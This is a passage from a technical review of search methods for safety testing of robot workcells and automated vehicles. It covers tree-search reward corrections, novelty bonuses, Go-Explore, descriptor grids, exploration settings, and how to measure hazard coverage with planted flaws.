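The most precise fix is to recompute the stored values. For every past episode, the program stores the path, the ordinary reward and the distance to the nearest failure in the archive. When a new failure enters the archive, the program measures each past episode's distance to it and keeps that distance if it is smaller than the stored one. If this lowers an episode's final reward by $\Delta$, the program subtracts $\Delta/N(s,a)$ from the average of each action the episode took inside the tree. In the example, lowering 200 rewards by 0.8 each immediately brings the average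 down to 0.2.

None of this needs new simulations. Even 1,000 episodes and 20 additions to the archive take at most 20,000 distance calculations. However, the branch keeps its 200 visits, so its exploration bonus stays small, and the search may now neglect any other hazard further along it.

Discounting old returns is easier to program. The backup uses a fixed step $\eta$,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,(q - Q(s,a))$$

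so the influence of old episodes fades. With $\eta = 0.05$, the average in the example falls below 0.7 after 10 visits instead of 120. But the search also forgets rare accidents. If one episode in 50 ends in an accident worth 1 and the others score 0, each accident raises the average by about 0.05, and over 90% of that gain has gone before the next one. A branch that the search has stopped visiting also keeps its outdated average, because discounting takes effect only when a new episode arrives.

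Starting a new tree removes all the old averages. If the archive changes only between runs, each tree has a fixed reward, but every tree has to learn again how to reach the robot. This is quick in a small cell but slow when each episode takes minutes. For a single long run with a full log, recomputing is probably better. Corso and colleagues describe no correction for old averages, and the lack of one may partly explain why so many of their failures were still of the original type.

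*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) trains several agents in sequence to find ways of scoring that work too often in the ice hockey game NHL 26. Each new agent, the equivalent of a new tree, gets no reward for strategies similar to those of its predecessors. An expert who reviewed the strategies found them similar to exploits that human playtesters had identified. The method uses policy learning rather than tree search, so it supports starting afresh with a larger archive but doesn't show how well a tree would do.

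### Keeping novelty apart from risk

A tree can also store novelty and reward as separate averages and combine them only when it selects an action. Baier and Kaisers (2025), in *Novelty in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested this in six board games. Each episode produces a value $V$ for the new position and a novelty score $N$, and the backup averages both. The search then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

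$$b\bar{N}_a + (1-b)\bar{V}_a + k\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}, \qquad b = \sqrt{\frac{\beta}{3n_a + \beta}}$$

where $\bar{N}_a$ and $\bar{V}_a$ are the two averages. The last term is the usual exploration bonus, with $n_a$, $n$ and $k$ in place of $N(s,a)$, $N(s)$ and $c$. The constant $\beta$ sets how quickly novelty loses its influence. With $\beta = 100$, its weight $b$ is 1 for an action without visits, 0.5 after 100 visits and 0.18 after 1,000.

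This design keeps outdated novelty scores out of the estimate of risk. The novelty average can still become outdated, but its weight keeps shrinking. The shrinking weight is a disadvantage for finding several hazards, because a long search will eventually return to whatever scores best. A tester could hold $b$ constant instead, although Baier and Kaisers did not try that.

They compared four novelty measures, all of which describe a position by its features. "White pawn on a3" is a feature in chess, and "worker behind the light curtain" could be one in a robot cell. The simplest measure adds a fixed bonus for each feature that has occurred in less than a chosen share of past positions. Another treats a position as novel if it has a higher value than every earlier position with one of its features.

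The remaining two estimate how familiar a position is, even if it has never occurred before. Let $\rho$ be the product of the frequencies of its features so far, and $\rho'$ the same product after counting the position once more. The estimated number of earlier visits, called a pseudocount, is

$$\hat{C} = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

and the novelty score is a constant $\alpha$ divided by $\sqrt{\hat{C}}$. The two versions differ only in whether they use raw facts or the more abstract features of a hand-written evaluation function. Suppose two features have each occurred in 10 of 100 states, but never together. Then $\rho = 0.1^2 = 0.01$ and $\rho' = (11/101)^2 \approx 0.0119$, which gives a pseudocount of about 5.3. A state that combines them therefore gets a smaller bonus than one with unfamiliar features. That helps against trivial variations, but a hazard that needs an unusual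 combination of ordinary actions would get little help.

With hand-written evaluation functions, novelty gave a statistically significant improvement in 22 of 40 combinations of game, search length and novelty measure. It helped in only six of the 20 combinations with 1,000 simulated games per move, but in 16 of the 20 with 5,000. With neural networks guiding the search, it helped in 27 of 36 combinations. The largest gain was in Knightthrough, a game played only with knights, where the search with novelty won 79.9% of its matches against the ordinary search. In Gomoku, novelty made no significant difference with the hand-written function but helped with a neural network.

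These experiments measured win rates, not the variety of what the search found, and they show that tuning $\alpha$ can be difficult. The best value for one pseudocount measure was 2 in Knightthrough, 0.01 in Othello and 0 in Gomoku. Baier and Kaisers used about 25,000 matches to tune each program, far more than would be practical for most safety tests. Computing time is a smaller problem, because the extra calculation took almost no time compared with running the neural networks. Those programs ran 1,000 to 1,500 simulations per second, and a detailed robot simulation is usually much slower.

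Soemers, Sironi and colleagues (2024) had used novelty more drastically in video games by removing positions that were not novel from the tree. Baier and Kaisers gave novelty a gradual influence instead, because removing positions invalidates the proof that tree search converges. For a hazard search, the greater risk of removing positions is that one that looks familiar may still lead to a hazard nobody has found.

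### Go-Explore

A selection formula has to choose well at every level before the search can return to a promising situation deep in the tree. Go-Explore, an algorithm that became known for its scores in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, stores such situations and returns to them directly. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, adapted it to find failures of a car at a crosswalk. The search works as follows:

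1. The program keeps an archive of cells. Each cell stands for a group of similar situations and holds one path that leads there.
2. It draws a cell at random, with better odds for cells that have high estimated rewards or few visits.
3. It replays the stored path to return to that situation, which requires a deterministic simulator.
4. From there it takes random actions. Every situation that fits no existing cell starts a new one.
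5. If a situation fits an existing cell, the program keeps the new path if it scores better or is shorter.

The odds in step 2 depend on an estimated value $v_c$ multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the program uses the cell. With the settings of Koren and Kochenderfer, this factor is approximately

$$1 + \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}} + 0.001}} + \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}} + 0.001}}$$

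A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen gets a factor of about 4.5. After one choice the factor drops to 1.4, and after 100 choices and 100 sightings it is 1.04. Novelty therefore matters mostly before the program first chooses a cell. The program updates $v_c$ from the best cell that follows, not from the average of all later episodes, so harmless routes are less likely to obscure a rare route to a high reward.

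Koren and Kochenderfer tested three versions of the crosswalk. In the easy version, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the centre of the car's lane, and the reward included the distance between car and pedestrian. In the medium version, the pedestrian started at 6 metres, and the reward no longer included that distance. The hard version matched the medium one but divided the five seconds into 100 steps instead of 50.

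| Version | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | found failures, including the likeliest | found failures | found failures, but the least likely ones |
| Medium | found none | found failures, likelier than Go-Explore's | found failures |
| Hard | found none | found none | found failures |

In Koren and Kochenderfer's study, halving the time step stopped tree search from finding a failure, so a tester whose search finds nothing may want to try longer steps before changing the algorithm. Go-Explore was better at finding a failure over a long sequence, but Koren and Kochenderfer scored each method by the likelihood of the best failure it found and did not count different hazards. They then used each failure as a starting point for policy learning, which made every failure more likely.

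Their cell definition would also work poorly for finding several hazards. Because they treated the simulator as a black box, they identified a cell only by the step number and an approximate version of the latest action. The 2020 robot cell, with eight steps and 30 actions, would have only 240 of these cells. Bending forward at step six would lead to the same one whether the worker was at the laser scanner or at the light curtain. Since each cell keeps one path, the program might discard the only route to a second hazard. If the simulator's state is available, it would be better to define cells by the worker's approximate position, the robot's current movement and the state of each safeguard.

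### A grid of the worst failures

A descriptor grid also stores paths in cells, but it keeps the most dangerous episode of each kind. The best-known version is MAP-Elites. A tester chooses a few descriptors and divides each into bands, so that each combination of bands forms one cell of the grid. The program fills some cells with random episodes. It then picks an occupied cell at random, copies its episode, changes an action or two and simulates the result. The program stores the new episode in its matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a less dangerous episode, which the new one replaces.

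The sensor mat example shows why this could help. Tree search once settled on the right end of the mat, where a gentle collision outscored anything it had found on the left. In a grid with one cell for each end, episodes on the right could never displace those on the left. Each side would supply about half of the new attempts, so the search would keep improving the route on the left until it reached the real hazard. This works only if the grid stores near misses as well as failures.

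A grid has no averages to correct and no $\lambda$ to tune, but the tester has to choose the number of cells. Four body regions, three safeguards and four phases of the robot's movement make 48 cells. Adding ten bands for the location of the collision makes 480, and 1,000 episodes would then allow only about two attempts per cell. If two hazards have the same descriptors, the grid keeps only the more severe one, but a complete log preserves both.

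Choosing groups at random does not guarantee variety if the choice within each group is greedy. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares several methods. One of them, QD, picks a random group of test cases and always runs the one with the lowest reward. It found many failures, but its test cases had low diversity. In the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, QD missed the failures around one combination of position and speed, and adding more test cases would hardly have helped. Plain random testing had the second-highest diversity of all the methods.

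### Failures of learned agents

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) avoid setting $\lambda$ by treating failure likelihood and diversity as separate goals. Their tool, INDAGO-Nexus, tests agents trained by trial and error. It searches for start conditions, such as a car's position and the parking spaces already in use. A surrogate, which is a small neural network trained on earlier data, predicts whether the agent will fail, so the tool can evaluate thousands of start conditions before simulating any.

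INDAGO-Nexus uses an evolutionary algorithm, not a tree. It combines and changes promising start conditions, and the first candidates it drops are those for which another is at least as good on both goals and better on one. In the earlier example, a repeat of A has the higher reward and B the greater distance, so the tool keeps both. It would also keep the circling worker, because nothing else is as far from the archive. When progress stalls, the tool adds one of the remaining candidates to the archive, either the one most likely to fail or the one with the best compromise between the two goals. It repeats the search until it has enough tests, then runs them on the real agent.

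Bartlett and colleagues compared the tool with its predecessor, INDAGO, which looks only for likely failures. They ran each one 50 times per agent and grouped failures by the agent's path. The median results were:

| Agent | Distinct failures, INDAGO-Nexus | Distinct failures, INDAGO | Reduction in time to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 7 | 5 | 18% |
| Self-driving car | 5.5 | 3 | 67% |
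| Walking humanoid | 1 | 1 | 36% |

On the parking task, INDAGO-Nexus found more kinds of failure than INDAGO even though it caused fewer failures in total (10 against 14.5). For the self-driving car, its failures started from slightly less varied conditions than INDAGO's, but the paths that followed were about twice as varied by the study's measure. The kinds of failure are groups produced by automatically clustering the paths, so seven groups do not necessarily represent seven different flaws.

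Bartlett and colleagues conclude that archiving the best compromise consistently gives more diversity than archiving the most likely failure. Their figures support this for parking, where compromise candidates led to seven distinct failures and the most likely candidates led to three or four. For the self-driving car, the most likely candidates led to slightly more failures (6 against 5 or 5.5). So even without $\lambda$, a tester still has to decide how to balance danger against difference, and the best choice depends on the system.

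More accurate predictions can make the repetition worse. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to predict where an agent will fail. When a genetic algorithm searched with the most accurate version of this model on a simulated self-driving car, 33.0 of its 36.8 failures per run were exact replays. The others fell into an average of 1.1 clusters. Ranking candidates by the same model's predictions instead gave 12.2 new failures in 4.8 clusters. Less accurate models helped the genetic algorithm cover more clusters, because their errors pushed it away from known failures. A better risk metric could have the same effect in a tree search, so a tester who improves the metric should recheck how varied the failures are.

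For agents that produce text, even defining the distance is difficult. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* could describe a hockey strategy in terms of the game, which let playtesters follow and adjust the method. It leaves agents that act through text to future work. Testing a language-model agent would require a distance that is small between differently worded failures with the same flaw. Otherwise, the search would earn its bonus for rewording a failure it had already found.

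A single search tree may also contain several distinct solutions that score well. *CEDAR* (2026) uses language models within a Monte Carlo tree search to adjust artificial-life simulations. Several solutions from one tree scored close to the best but produced clearly different population changes. This diversity came from the tree's branching, not from a bonus for diversity. The goal was optimisation rather than finding failures, and the paper gives examples but doesn't count the distinct solutions. Still, a safety tester can apply the idea with almost no extra work by sorting all high-scoring episodes by descriptor after a search, instead of replaying only the best. This may reveal a second hazard that the search reached once and then left.

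## Spreading episodes across the tree and across regions

A tester can change how the search distributes its episodes without changing the reward. They can adjust the tree's settings, or divide the possible behaviour into regions and make sure that each region gets some episodes.

### The exploration constant

In the two-branch example, raising the exploration constant $c$ from 0.5 to 2 increased visits to the weaker branch from about 15 to 120. This extra exploration has little downside when there are only two actions.

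With 30 actions, raising $c$ takes many visits away from the best one. If the search visits a node 1,000 times and one action averages 0.3 more than the other 29, that action gets about 600 visits with $c = 0.5$ but only about 71 with $c = 2$. When a hazard requires the right action at several nodes in a row, only 7% of the episodes with $c = 2$ will take even the first of those steps.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of $c$ in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018). Their search had to make a simulated car reach a speed of 100 and then slow to 65 by the last second of a 30-second drive. They combined tree search with three optimisation methods and ran each combination ten times:

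| Exploration constant | Successful runs out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1.0 | 20 |

A very small constant clearly hurt performance, but raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 made almost no difference. These values are easier to reuse than most because Zhang and colleagues rescaled all scores to between 0 and 1. Their bonus has a factor of 2 under the square root, so their 0.5 corresponds to about 0.7 in the formula without that factor.

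The rescaling divides every score by the worst one in the tree, so one episode with an extreme score pushes all the other rescaled scores close together. If the worst score is 1,000, two branches with scores of 10 and 20 end up at 0.99 and 0.98, and the search barely distinguishes between them. Capping extreme scores before rescaling avoids this.

The visit counts at the root show whether $c$ is badly wrong. If one action has almost all the visits, $c$ is probably too small. If the visits are nearly even although the averages clearly differ, $c$ is too large, and the search will probably need as many episodes as random search to find its first failure.

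### How many actions enter the tree

Larger values of the widening constants $k$ and $\alpha$ let more actions into the tree, but each action then gets fewer visits and the tree stays shallow. Zhang and colleagues used $k = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, which widens the tree much faster than a square root does. For a node with 30 possible actions, the limits would be:

| Settings | Actions after 10 visits | After 50 visits | After 200 visits | Visits until all 30 are in |
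|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4 | 8 | 15 | 842 |
| $k = 2$, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 7 | 15 | 29 | 211 |
| $k = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.85$ | 5 | 20 | 30 | 80 |

The third setting allows few actions at nodes with few visits and more as visits increase. This suits a hazard search, because an action missing at the root excludes far more behaviour than one missing at the sixth step.

A tester can also use different rules at different depths, such as trying every first action once and applying widening from the second step on. Trying all 30 first actions takes 30 episodes, about a tenth of a 320-episode search. One visit is a weak test of an action, but the search can later return to any of the 30.

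The order in which actions enter the tree also matters. An ordinary search adds them at random. Zhang and colleagues instead use an optimisation method to select the most promising untried action, which makes sense when one failure is enough. This could be a disadvantage when looking for several hazards, because the method may favour actions similar to those already doing well.

The settings are too narrow if many first actions never entered the tree. They are too wide if most actions in the tree have only one or two visits, because that leaves almost no data to guide the search.

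### The average or the best episode

The backup can store the highest reward of any episode through an action, instead of the average. Harmless episodes then don't lower the stored value of an action that led to a rare accident.

Suppose 20 episodes have gone left and 20 right. On the left, one ended in a severe accident and scored 1, and the other 19 scored 0. On the right, all 20 were near misses and scored 0.5 each.

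| Value stored for each side | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between the two | 0.525 | 0.5 |

If the search uses averages, it goes right and may never return to the accident, whereas using the maximum sends it left to explore the area around it.

The maximum keeps the search from neglecting the first hazard, but it never falls. Even if the next 500 episodes on the left find nothing new, the left side keeps its value of 1. With $c = 0.5$, the search would have to run more than 480 million episodes before the exploration bonus made up the difference of 0.5 and sent it back to the right. If the near misses on the right lie close to a second hazard, the search won't find it.

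In this example, the search keeps exploring both sides if each node stores a value halfway between the average and the maximum. But the right mixture depends on the scores, and a tester would have to find it by trial.

Another problem is that some simulations draw the worker's walking speed at random in each episode, so the same actions can score differently. If scores on two identical branches are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is about 0.91 after 10 episodes and 0.99 after 100. The branch with more visits looks better only because it has had more chances at a high score, and the search then visits it even more.

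The reward for repeats can drop during a search. Unlike an average, a stored maximum doesn't fall as lower rewards come in, so the program has to recalculate it from the log each time a failure enters the archive.

In the thesis, Huck propagates the highest risk within an episode up the tree. This is a different kind of maximum because it determines only how to score one episode, not how to combine the scores of many.

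Logging both the average and the maximum for each first action is useful whichever one the search uses. A low average with a high maximum suggests a rare accident that is worth running more episodes on, while a high average with a maximum just below the value of an unsafe state suggests that the search has settled on a near miss.

### Choosing actions by chance

The selection formula always picks the action with the highest total. A search can instead draw its actions at random, giving better actions a higher probability. A common rule is

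$$P(a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over all actions $b$ in the tree at $s$. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how strongly the search prefers high averages.

In the two-branch example, where the averages differ by 0.3, a temperature of 0.1 sends 4.7% of the episodes to the weaker side. This is about 47 of 1,000 episodes, compared with 15 under the standard formula, and about 470 of 10,000, compared with 23. Because the share stays constant, running the search longer keeps improving the chance of finding the second hazard.

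The drawback is that the search never fully concentrates on one path. Suppose reaching a hazard takes eight steps, each with two options that differ by 0.3 in value, and the higher-valued option is always correct. At a temperature of 0.1, 68% of episodes take all eight steps correctly, compared with 8% at a temperature of 0.3.

Like $c$, the temperature has to suit the scale of the rewards. If a search with this rule still sends almost every episode down the same path, the temperature is too low. If the average score stops improving long before the search reaches an unsafe state, the temperature may be too high.

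A simpler method is to pick the first action at random in a fixed share of episodes, ignoring the averages. This spreads visits across all the first actions, but each gets few when there are 30 of them. If 100 of 1,000 episodes start at random, each first action gets about three of those on average.

### Even visits and coverage

More exploration delays the collapse onto one hazard, but it does not define what the search should cover. In the robot cell, turning 45 degrees left and turning 90 degrees left are different actions, so a search can divide its visits evenly between them and never approach the right side. Different first actions can also lead to the same place. A worker who turns left and then right may reach the same light curtain as one who walks straight ahead.

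The tree is also too large to cover evenly. With 30 actions available at each step, the first three steps alone have 27,000 possible combinations, so 1,000 episodes can cover fewer than 4% of them.

To claim coverage, a tester must first name the regions, such as the two sides of a cell or the ways past each safeguard. The program can then reserve some episodes for each. In the two-branch example, reserving half of the 1,000 episodes and dividing them equally would give each side at least 250. The chance of exposing the hazard on the weaker side would rise from 26% to over 99%, and the search could still allocate the other 500 episodes freely.

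This works only with a small number of regions. With 50 regions, each would get ten reserved episodes, and a hazard that appears in 2% of a region's episodes would have an 18% chance of turning up in those ten.

Regions are easiest to define by what the worker does, because the program can enforce this. Defining them by what happens, such as where the collision occurs, is harder because the outcome is known only after the simulation. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that in complex systems it is hard to predict which inputs will steer the output into a chosen region.

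### A tree that chooses regions

Zhang and colleagues built this kind of division into the tree. In their car example, they divided a 30-second drive into five blocks and held the two inputs, throttle and brake, constant within each block. They split the throttle range into three parts and the brake range into five, which gives 15 regions for each block. An action in the tree is a choice of region, such as "low throttle and hard braking".

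The search proceeds as follows:

1. The tree chooses a region for each of the first few blocks, using a selection formula, and adds one new region for the next block.
2. A hill-climbing method tries exact throttle and brake values for 5 to 15 seconds. It changes the values repeatedly in directions that seem to improve the score. In the blocks the tree has dealt with, it must stay inside the chosen regions.
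3. The best score it finds becomes the value of the new node. Every node above takes the best value among its children, so the method uses a maximum backup.
4. After 20 to 40 nodes, hill climbing spends up to 300 more seconds in the most promising regions.

The complete tree would have 813,616 nodes, so the search sees only a tiny part of it.

The score is a safety margin, positive while the car obeys the rule and negative once the car breaks it. Hill climbing is difficult to use alone on the rule in the table of exploration constants, which the car breaks only if it goes faster than 100 and then brakes to 65 at the end. The score for this rule is the larger of two numbers: how far the top speed falls short of 100, and how far the final speed lies above 65. At a constant speed of 82.5, both are 17.5. Driving faster early on lowers only the first number and braking at the end lowers only the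 second, so hill climbing has to make both changes at once to lower the score. The tree search can choose high throttle for an early block and hard braking for the last, so that hill climbing starts in the right area.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight safety rules, five for an automatic transmission, two for a fuel controller and one for a robot that moves with thrusters. They compared the two-layer search with Breach, an existing tool that uses the same hill-climbing methods without a tree. Each combination ran ten times per rule, so the totals are out of 80:

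| Hill-climbing method | Without a tree | With a tree | With a tree and progressive widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| Global Nelder-Mead | 30 | 66 | 67 |
| Simulated annealing | 25 | 65 | 69 |

Without a tree, two of the three methods did worse than random sampling, which succeeded in 41 of 80 runs. The tree helped most on the hardest rules. For the rule about speeding up and then braking, the three methods succeeded in 4, 0 and 0 of ten runs without a tree, and in 7, 7 and 8 with one. The additional exploration took time. With CMA-ES, successful runs on this rule averaged 787 seconds with the basic tree and 209 without it.

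On one of the fuel-controller rules, random sampling succeeded in all ten runs, while no version with a tree succeeded in more than eight. The comparison may also slightly favour the tree, because Zhang and colleagues reported settings that had given good results across all eight rules.

The choice of regions can keep the search from finding a failure. When Zhang and colleagues divided the 30-second drive into three blocks instead of five, none of their 30 runs broke the speed rule. With five blocks, 19 did, and with ten blocks, which make the search space much larger, 14 did. A tester who finds no failures should therefore try another division before concluding that the system is safe.

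These success rates are for finding a single failure, because the search stops at the first one. To look for several hazards, a tester would have to continue the search and reserve time for each region of the first block. Otherwise the maximum backup would keep drawing the search back to its first failure.

### Ordering a worker's mistakes

In the study of worker errors, Huck and colleagues reduced the search space before simulating anything. Four actions in six positions give $4^6 = 4{,}096$ sequences. Most are impossible, because the worker can't put down a part without first picking one up. They used a small model of the workflow to rule these out, which left 266.

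In the first stage, the program simulated the possible sequences in order of their error distance from the normal workflow. In the second, where it adjusted the worker's speed and the part's position to raise the risk, it made at most eight attempts per sequence. The averages over ten runs were:

| Method | Hazardous sequences with 500 simulations | With 300 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 34 | 16.9 |
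| Drawn at random, with risk as the weight | 23.7 | 11.9 |
| Random search | 26.7 | 17.2 |

With 500 simulations, even the worst run that took the highest risk first found 30 sequences, while the best random run found 29.

The division of the budget probably explains why this advantage disappeared at 300 simulations. The program could use up to 60% of its simulations for the first stage. With a budget of 500, that is 300 simulations, enough to try all 266 sequences and leave 234 simulations for raising the risk. With a budget of 300, it is 180, so the program never tried the 86 sequences furthest from the normal workflow. Random search would also have tried about 180 different sequences, but drawn from the whole set.

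Even with the smaller budget, the tree search had some advantages over random search. The hazardous sequences it found were closer to normal work, with an average error distance of 2.6 compared with 3.0, so they may be more likely in practice. The number it found also varied less between runs, from 14 to 19 compared with 9 to 24 for random search.

Huck and colleagues explain that choosing by chance, the method in the second row of the table, wasted simulations on low-risk sequences with little chance of exposing a hazard. Weighting by risk does not prevent this when there are many low-risk sequences. If 20 sequences have a risk of 1.6 and 140 have a risk of 0.4, the second group receives 64% of the draws. The exponential rule with a temperature of 0.2 would give it less than 2%.

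These averages count sequences, so they do not show whether every run exposed the dangers from both the robot and the vehicle.

### An abstract model that lists candidates

A detailed simulation is too slow to test every sequence, while a simple model can cover them all but leaves out speeds and forces. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) uses the simple model to list every sequence that might be dangerous and the simulator to test those.

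In the control-panel workplace, the simple model records where the part is, whether the robot is running and whether the worker is in its workspace. The model counts a collision if the robot is running while the worker is there. It has only 90 states, and an algorithm from control theory takes no more than a second to find every sequence that leads to a collision, whereas running 500 simulations takes about 30 minutes.

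Listing all the sequences is an important difference from ordinary model checkers, which test a simple model against a safety rule and usually return one example of a failure. The user then has to repair the flaw and run the checker again, the same cycle that Huck and colleagues found impractical in their first robot cell.

When the worker enters the scanner field, the model allows the robot to stop either before or after the worker reaches it, to avoid overlooking dangers. The simulator then receives only the worker's actions and calculates when the robot actually stops.

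In the thesis, Huck compares this two-level analysis with tree search and random search in three workplaces. All methods had 500 simulations per run and ten runs per workplace. The two-level analysis found more unsafe sequences than tree search in all three:

| Workplace | Possible sequences | Listed by the simple model | Confirmed in simulation | Not confirmed | Unsafe but not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
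| Control panel | 17,441 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gearbox, no light curtain | 366 | 83 | 45 | 38 | 11 |
| Gearbox, slow light curtain | 366 | 83 | 13 | 70 | 0 |

For the control panel, the 2022 paper gives 22 confirmed sequences, which matches the text of the thesis, but the thesis's results table gives 21. For the gearbox without a light curtain, the paper gives 44 confirmed and 39 unconfirmed sequences. Each count differs by one from the thesis.

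An unconfirmed sequence may still be unsafe. With 83 candidates and 500 simulations, each candidate gets only six attempts, and a collision may require a walking speed not used in any of them. Huck therefore tested a version that began with extreme values, such as the fastest walking speed. This version found slightly more unsafe sequences than one with random values, and the collisions were clearly more dangerous.

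The last column contains the most serious errors. One of the 11 unlisted cases was the accident in which the worker's elbow pressed the start button. In the simple model, the robot started only when the worker chose to press a button, so no sequence in it could contain this accident. Tree search found it because the simulator included the worker's body. The number of unlisted cases may be higher, since the table includes only those that tree search or random search found.

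Huck could have simulated every possible gearbox sequence once, but did not test this approach. There are only 366 sequences, including the unlisted ones, so a budget of 500 would have been enough. The two-level analysis is more valuable in the control-panel workplace, where simulating all 17,441 sequences once would take about 17 hours at the same speed.

Tree search found more unsafe sequences than random search in the two workplaces where such sequences were rarer. These were the control panel, where at least 0.13% of the possible sequences were unsafe, and the gearbox with a light curtain, where at least 3.6% were. It found fewer at the gearbox without a light curtain, where at least 15% were unsafe. These percentages count both confirmed and unlisted sequences. Where unsafe sequences are common, random search finds many simply by trying different ones. Huck suggests that tree search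 instead settled on certain sequences and repeated them with new walking speeds and positions. This would also explain why its collisions were more dangerous on average.

Huck tested this by varying how quickly the light curtain stopped the robot. Random search found more unsafe sequences than tree search when the response was slow, but tree search found more as the response became faster and accidents rarer. A tester who sees many failures in the first random episodes may therefore find a wider variety by continuing with random search than by switching to tree search.

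### Filling the tree beforehand

Huck and colleagues suggest splitting the simulation budget between the two-level analysis and a search that uses only the simulator, to catch accidents like the one with the elbow. At the gearbox, running three simulations for each of the 83 candidates would leave about 250 for tree search.

In the thesis, Huck proposes combining the candidates and the tree search more closely, by starting the search with the candidates already in its tree and letting it depart from them. Huck did not test this, but it would be simple to set up. The program would simulate each candidate once and back up the result as for any other episode. At the control panel this would use 22 of the 500 simulations, and the search would begin with several known routes to danger.

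Progressive widening could delay the search from trying new actions at nodes the candidates pass through. Suppose ten candidates pass through a node and continue with five different actions. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the search can't add a sixth action until the node has more than 25 visits. An accident that isn't among the candidates may need a new action there, so it would be better not to count the candidates' actions toward the widening limit.

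Search in a full tree can also concentrate its episodes on the most dangerous candidate. Grouping the candidates by descriptor and giving each group its own tree would prevent one group from receiving all the episodes.

### Drawing failures from a learned policy

A search can also train a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability for each possible action in each situation. The usual way to get a failure from a trained policy is to choose the most probable action at every step, but in a deterministic simulator this produces the same failure on every run. Lipkis and Agogino instead use a learned failure policy as a sampling distribution, drawing actions at random according to their probabilities. Repeated draws give a variety of failures instead of the single best one.

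If a policy sends the worker left with a probability of 60%, right with 30% and straight ahead with 10%, always choosing the most probable action shows only failures on the left. A hundred random draws would include about 30 episodes on the right and 10 straight ahead. But sampling can't restore variety that the policy has lost in training. If the probability of going right has fallen to 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 draws to have a 95% chance of going right at least once.

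A finished search tree can also serve as a distribution, with the visit counts as weights. In the two-branch example, where the counts are 985 and 15, only 1.5% of new episodes would go left. Using the square roots of the counts raises this to 11%. The new episodes would still use the tree's information about how to reach danger on each side, but they would be less concentrated on the most-visited branch.

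## Testing a search on hazards that were planted

A tester who adapts a search to find more hazards needs to know whether the change worked. The tester can't tell from a real system, because nobody knows how many hazards it contains. If the tester plants the hazards, they can count the ones each search finds and misses.

### Setting up the trial

The usual way to plant a hazard is to add a flaw that makes a model violate a safety condition it previously met. The 2020 robot cell had only one flaw per model. A test of coverage needs all the flaws in the same model, so that a search can miss some by converging on one.

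Each planted flaw should have its own switch in the simulation. With every switch off, a search should find no failures. If it finds one, the cause is a flaw nobody planted or a fault in the simulator. With one switch on, the tester should be able to write by hand at least one episode that ends in a failure. Otherwise the flaw may be impossible to trigger, and every search would miss it.

The switches also show which flaw caused a failure. The tester replays the failing episode once per flaw, with only that flaw switched on. With four flaws and 200 failures, this takes 800 replays. If two flaws each cause the failure on their own, the tester counts it for both. If no single flaw causes it, the failure needs a combination of flaws, which the tester should list as a separate hazard.

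Scoring by switches is also better than scoring by descriptors when the search earns a diversity bonus for new descriptors. Such a search will do well on a descriptor count even if all its failures come from one flaw.

Whoever tunes the search shouldn't know where the flaws are, and should set the exploration constant, the risk metric and the descriptors on a different model. Start states chosen to suit the flaws, as in the 2020 tests, can also make the test unrealistically easy, because a user who doesn't know about a flaw can't choose start states to suit it. For their 2021 study, Huck and colleagues asked people who hadn't helped develop the method to design and build the workplaces, so that the hazards wouldn't be too easy to find.

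Every method should get the same budget, and any preparation should count toward it. *SimFusion* (2026), which tests automated driving systems with simulators of different accuracy, relies on a predictor that the tester has to prepare first. It took an average of 44 seconds to find and confirm a failure excluding that preparation and 62 seconds including it, even though six search runs shared the same predictor. A competing method took 99 seconds including its own preparation.

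### Measuring coverage

Suppose the model contains $K$ planted hazards. For one run, let $n_i$ be the number of failures that expose hazard $i$, $n$ the sum of all the $n_i$, and $t_i$ the episode that first exposed hazard $i$. Let $F$ be the number of hazards that the run exposed at least once. The main measures are:

- coverage, $F/K$
- full coverage, the share of runs in which $F = K$
- episodes to the first hazard, $\min_i t_i$
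- episodes to the last hazard, $\max_i t_i$, which exists only if the run found all of them
- share of repeats, $(n-F)/n$
- evenness, $-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i = n_i/n$ and a hazard that the run never found adds zero.

Evenness is 1 if the run exposed every hazard equally often and 0 if it exposed only one.

Here are two invented logs from a model with four planted hazards. Both have 1,000 episodes and 200 failures.

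| | Log 1 | Log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per hazard | 194, 6, 0, 0 | 80, 60, 40, 20 |
| First exposed at episode | 40, 610, never, never | 70, 180, 420, 790 |
| Coverage | 50% | 100% |
| Episodes to first hazard | 40 | 70 |
| Episodes to last hazard | not reached | 790 |
| Share of repeats | 99% | 98% |
| Evenness | 0.10 | 0.92 |

The two searches are equal by failure count, and Log 1 is better by time to first failure. The share of repeats hardly differs between them, because almost every failure in a long log is a repeat. The share is useful for estimating how much simulation time a search wasted, but not for comparing coverage.

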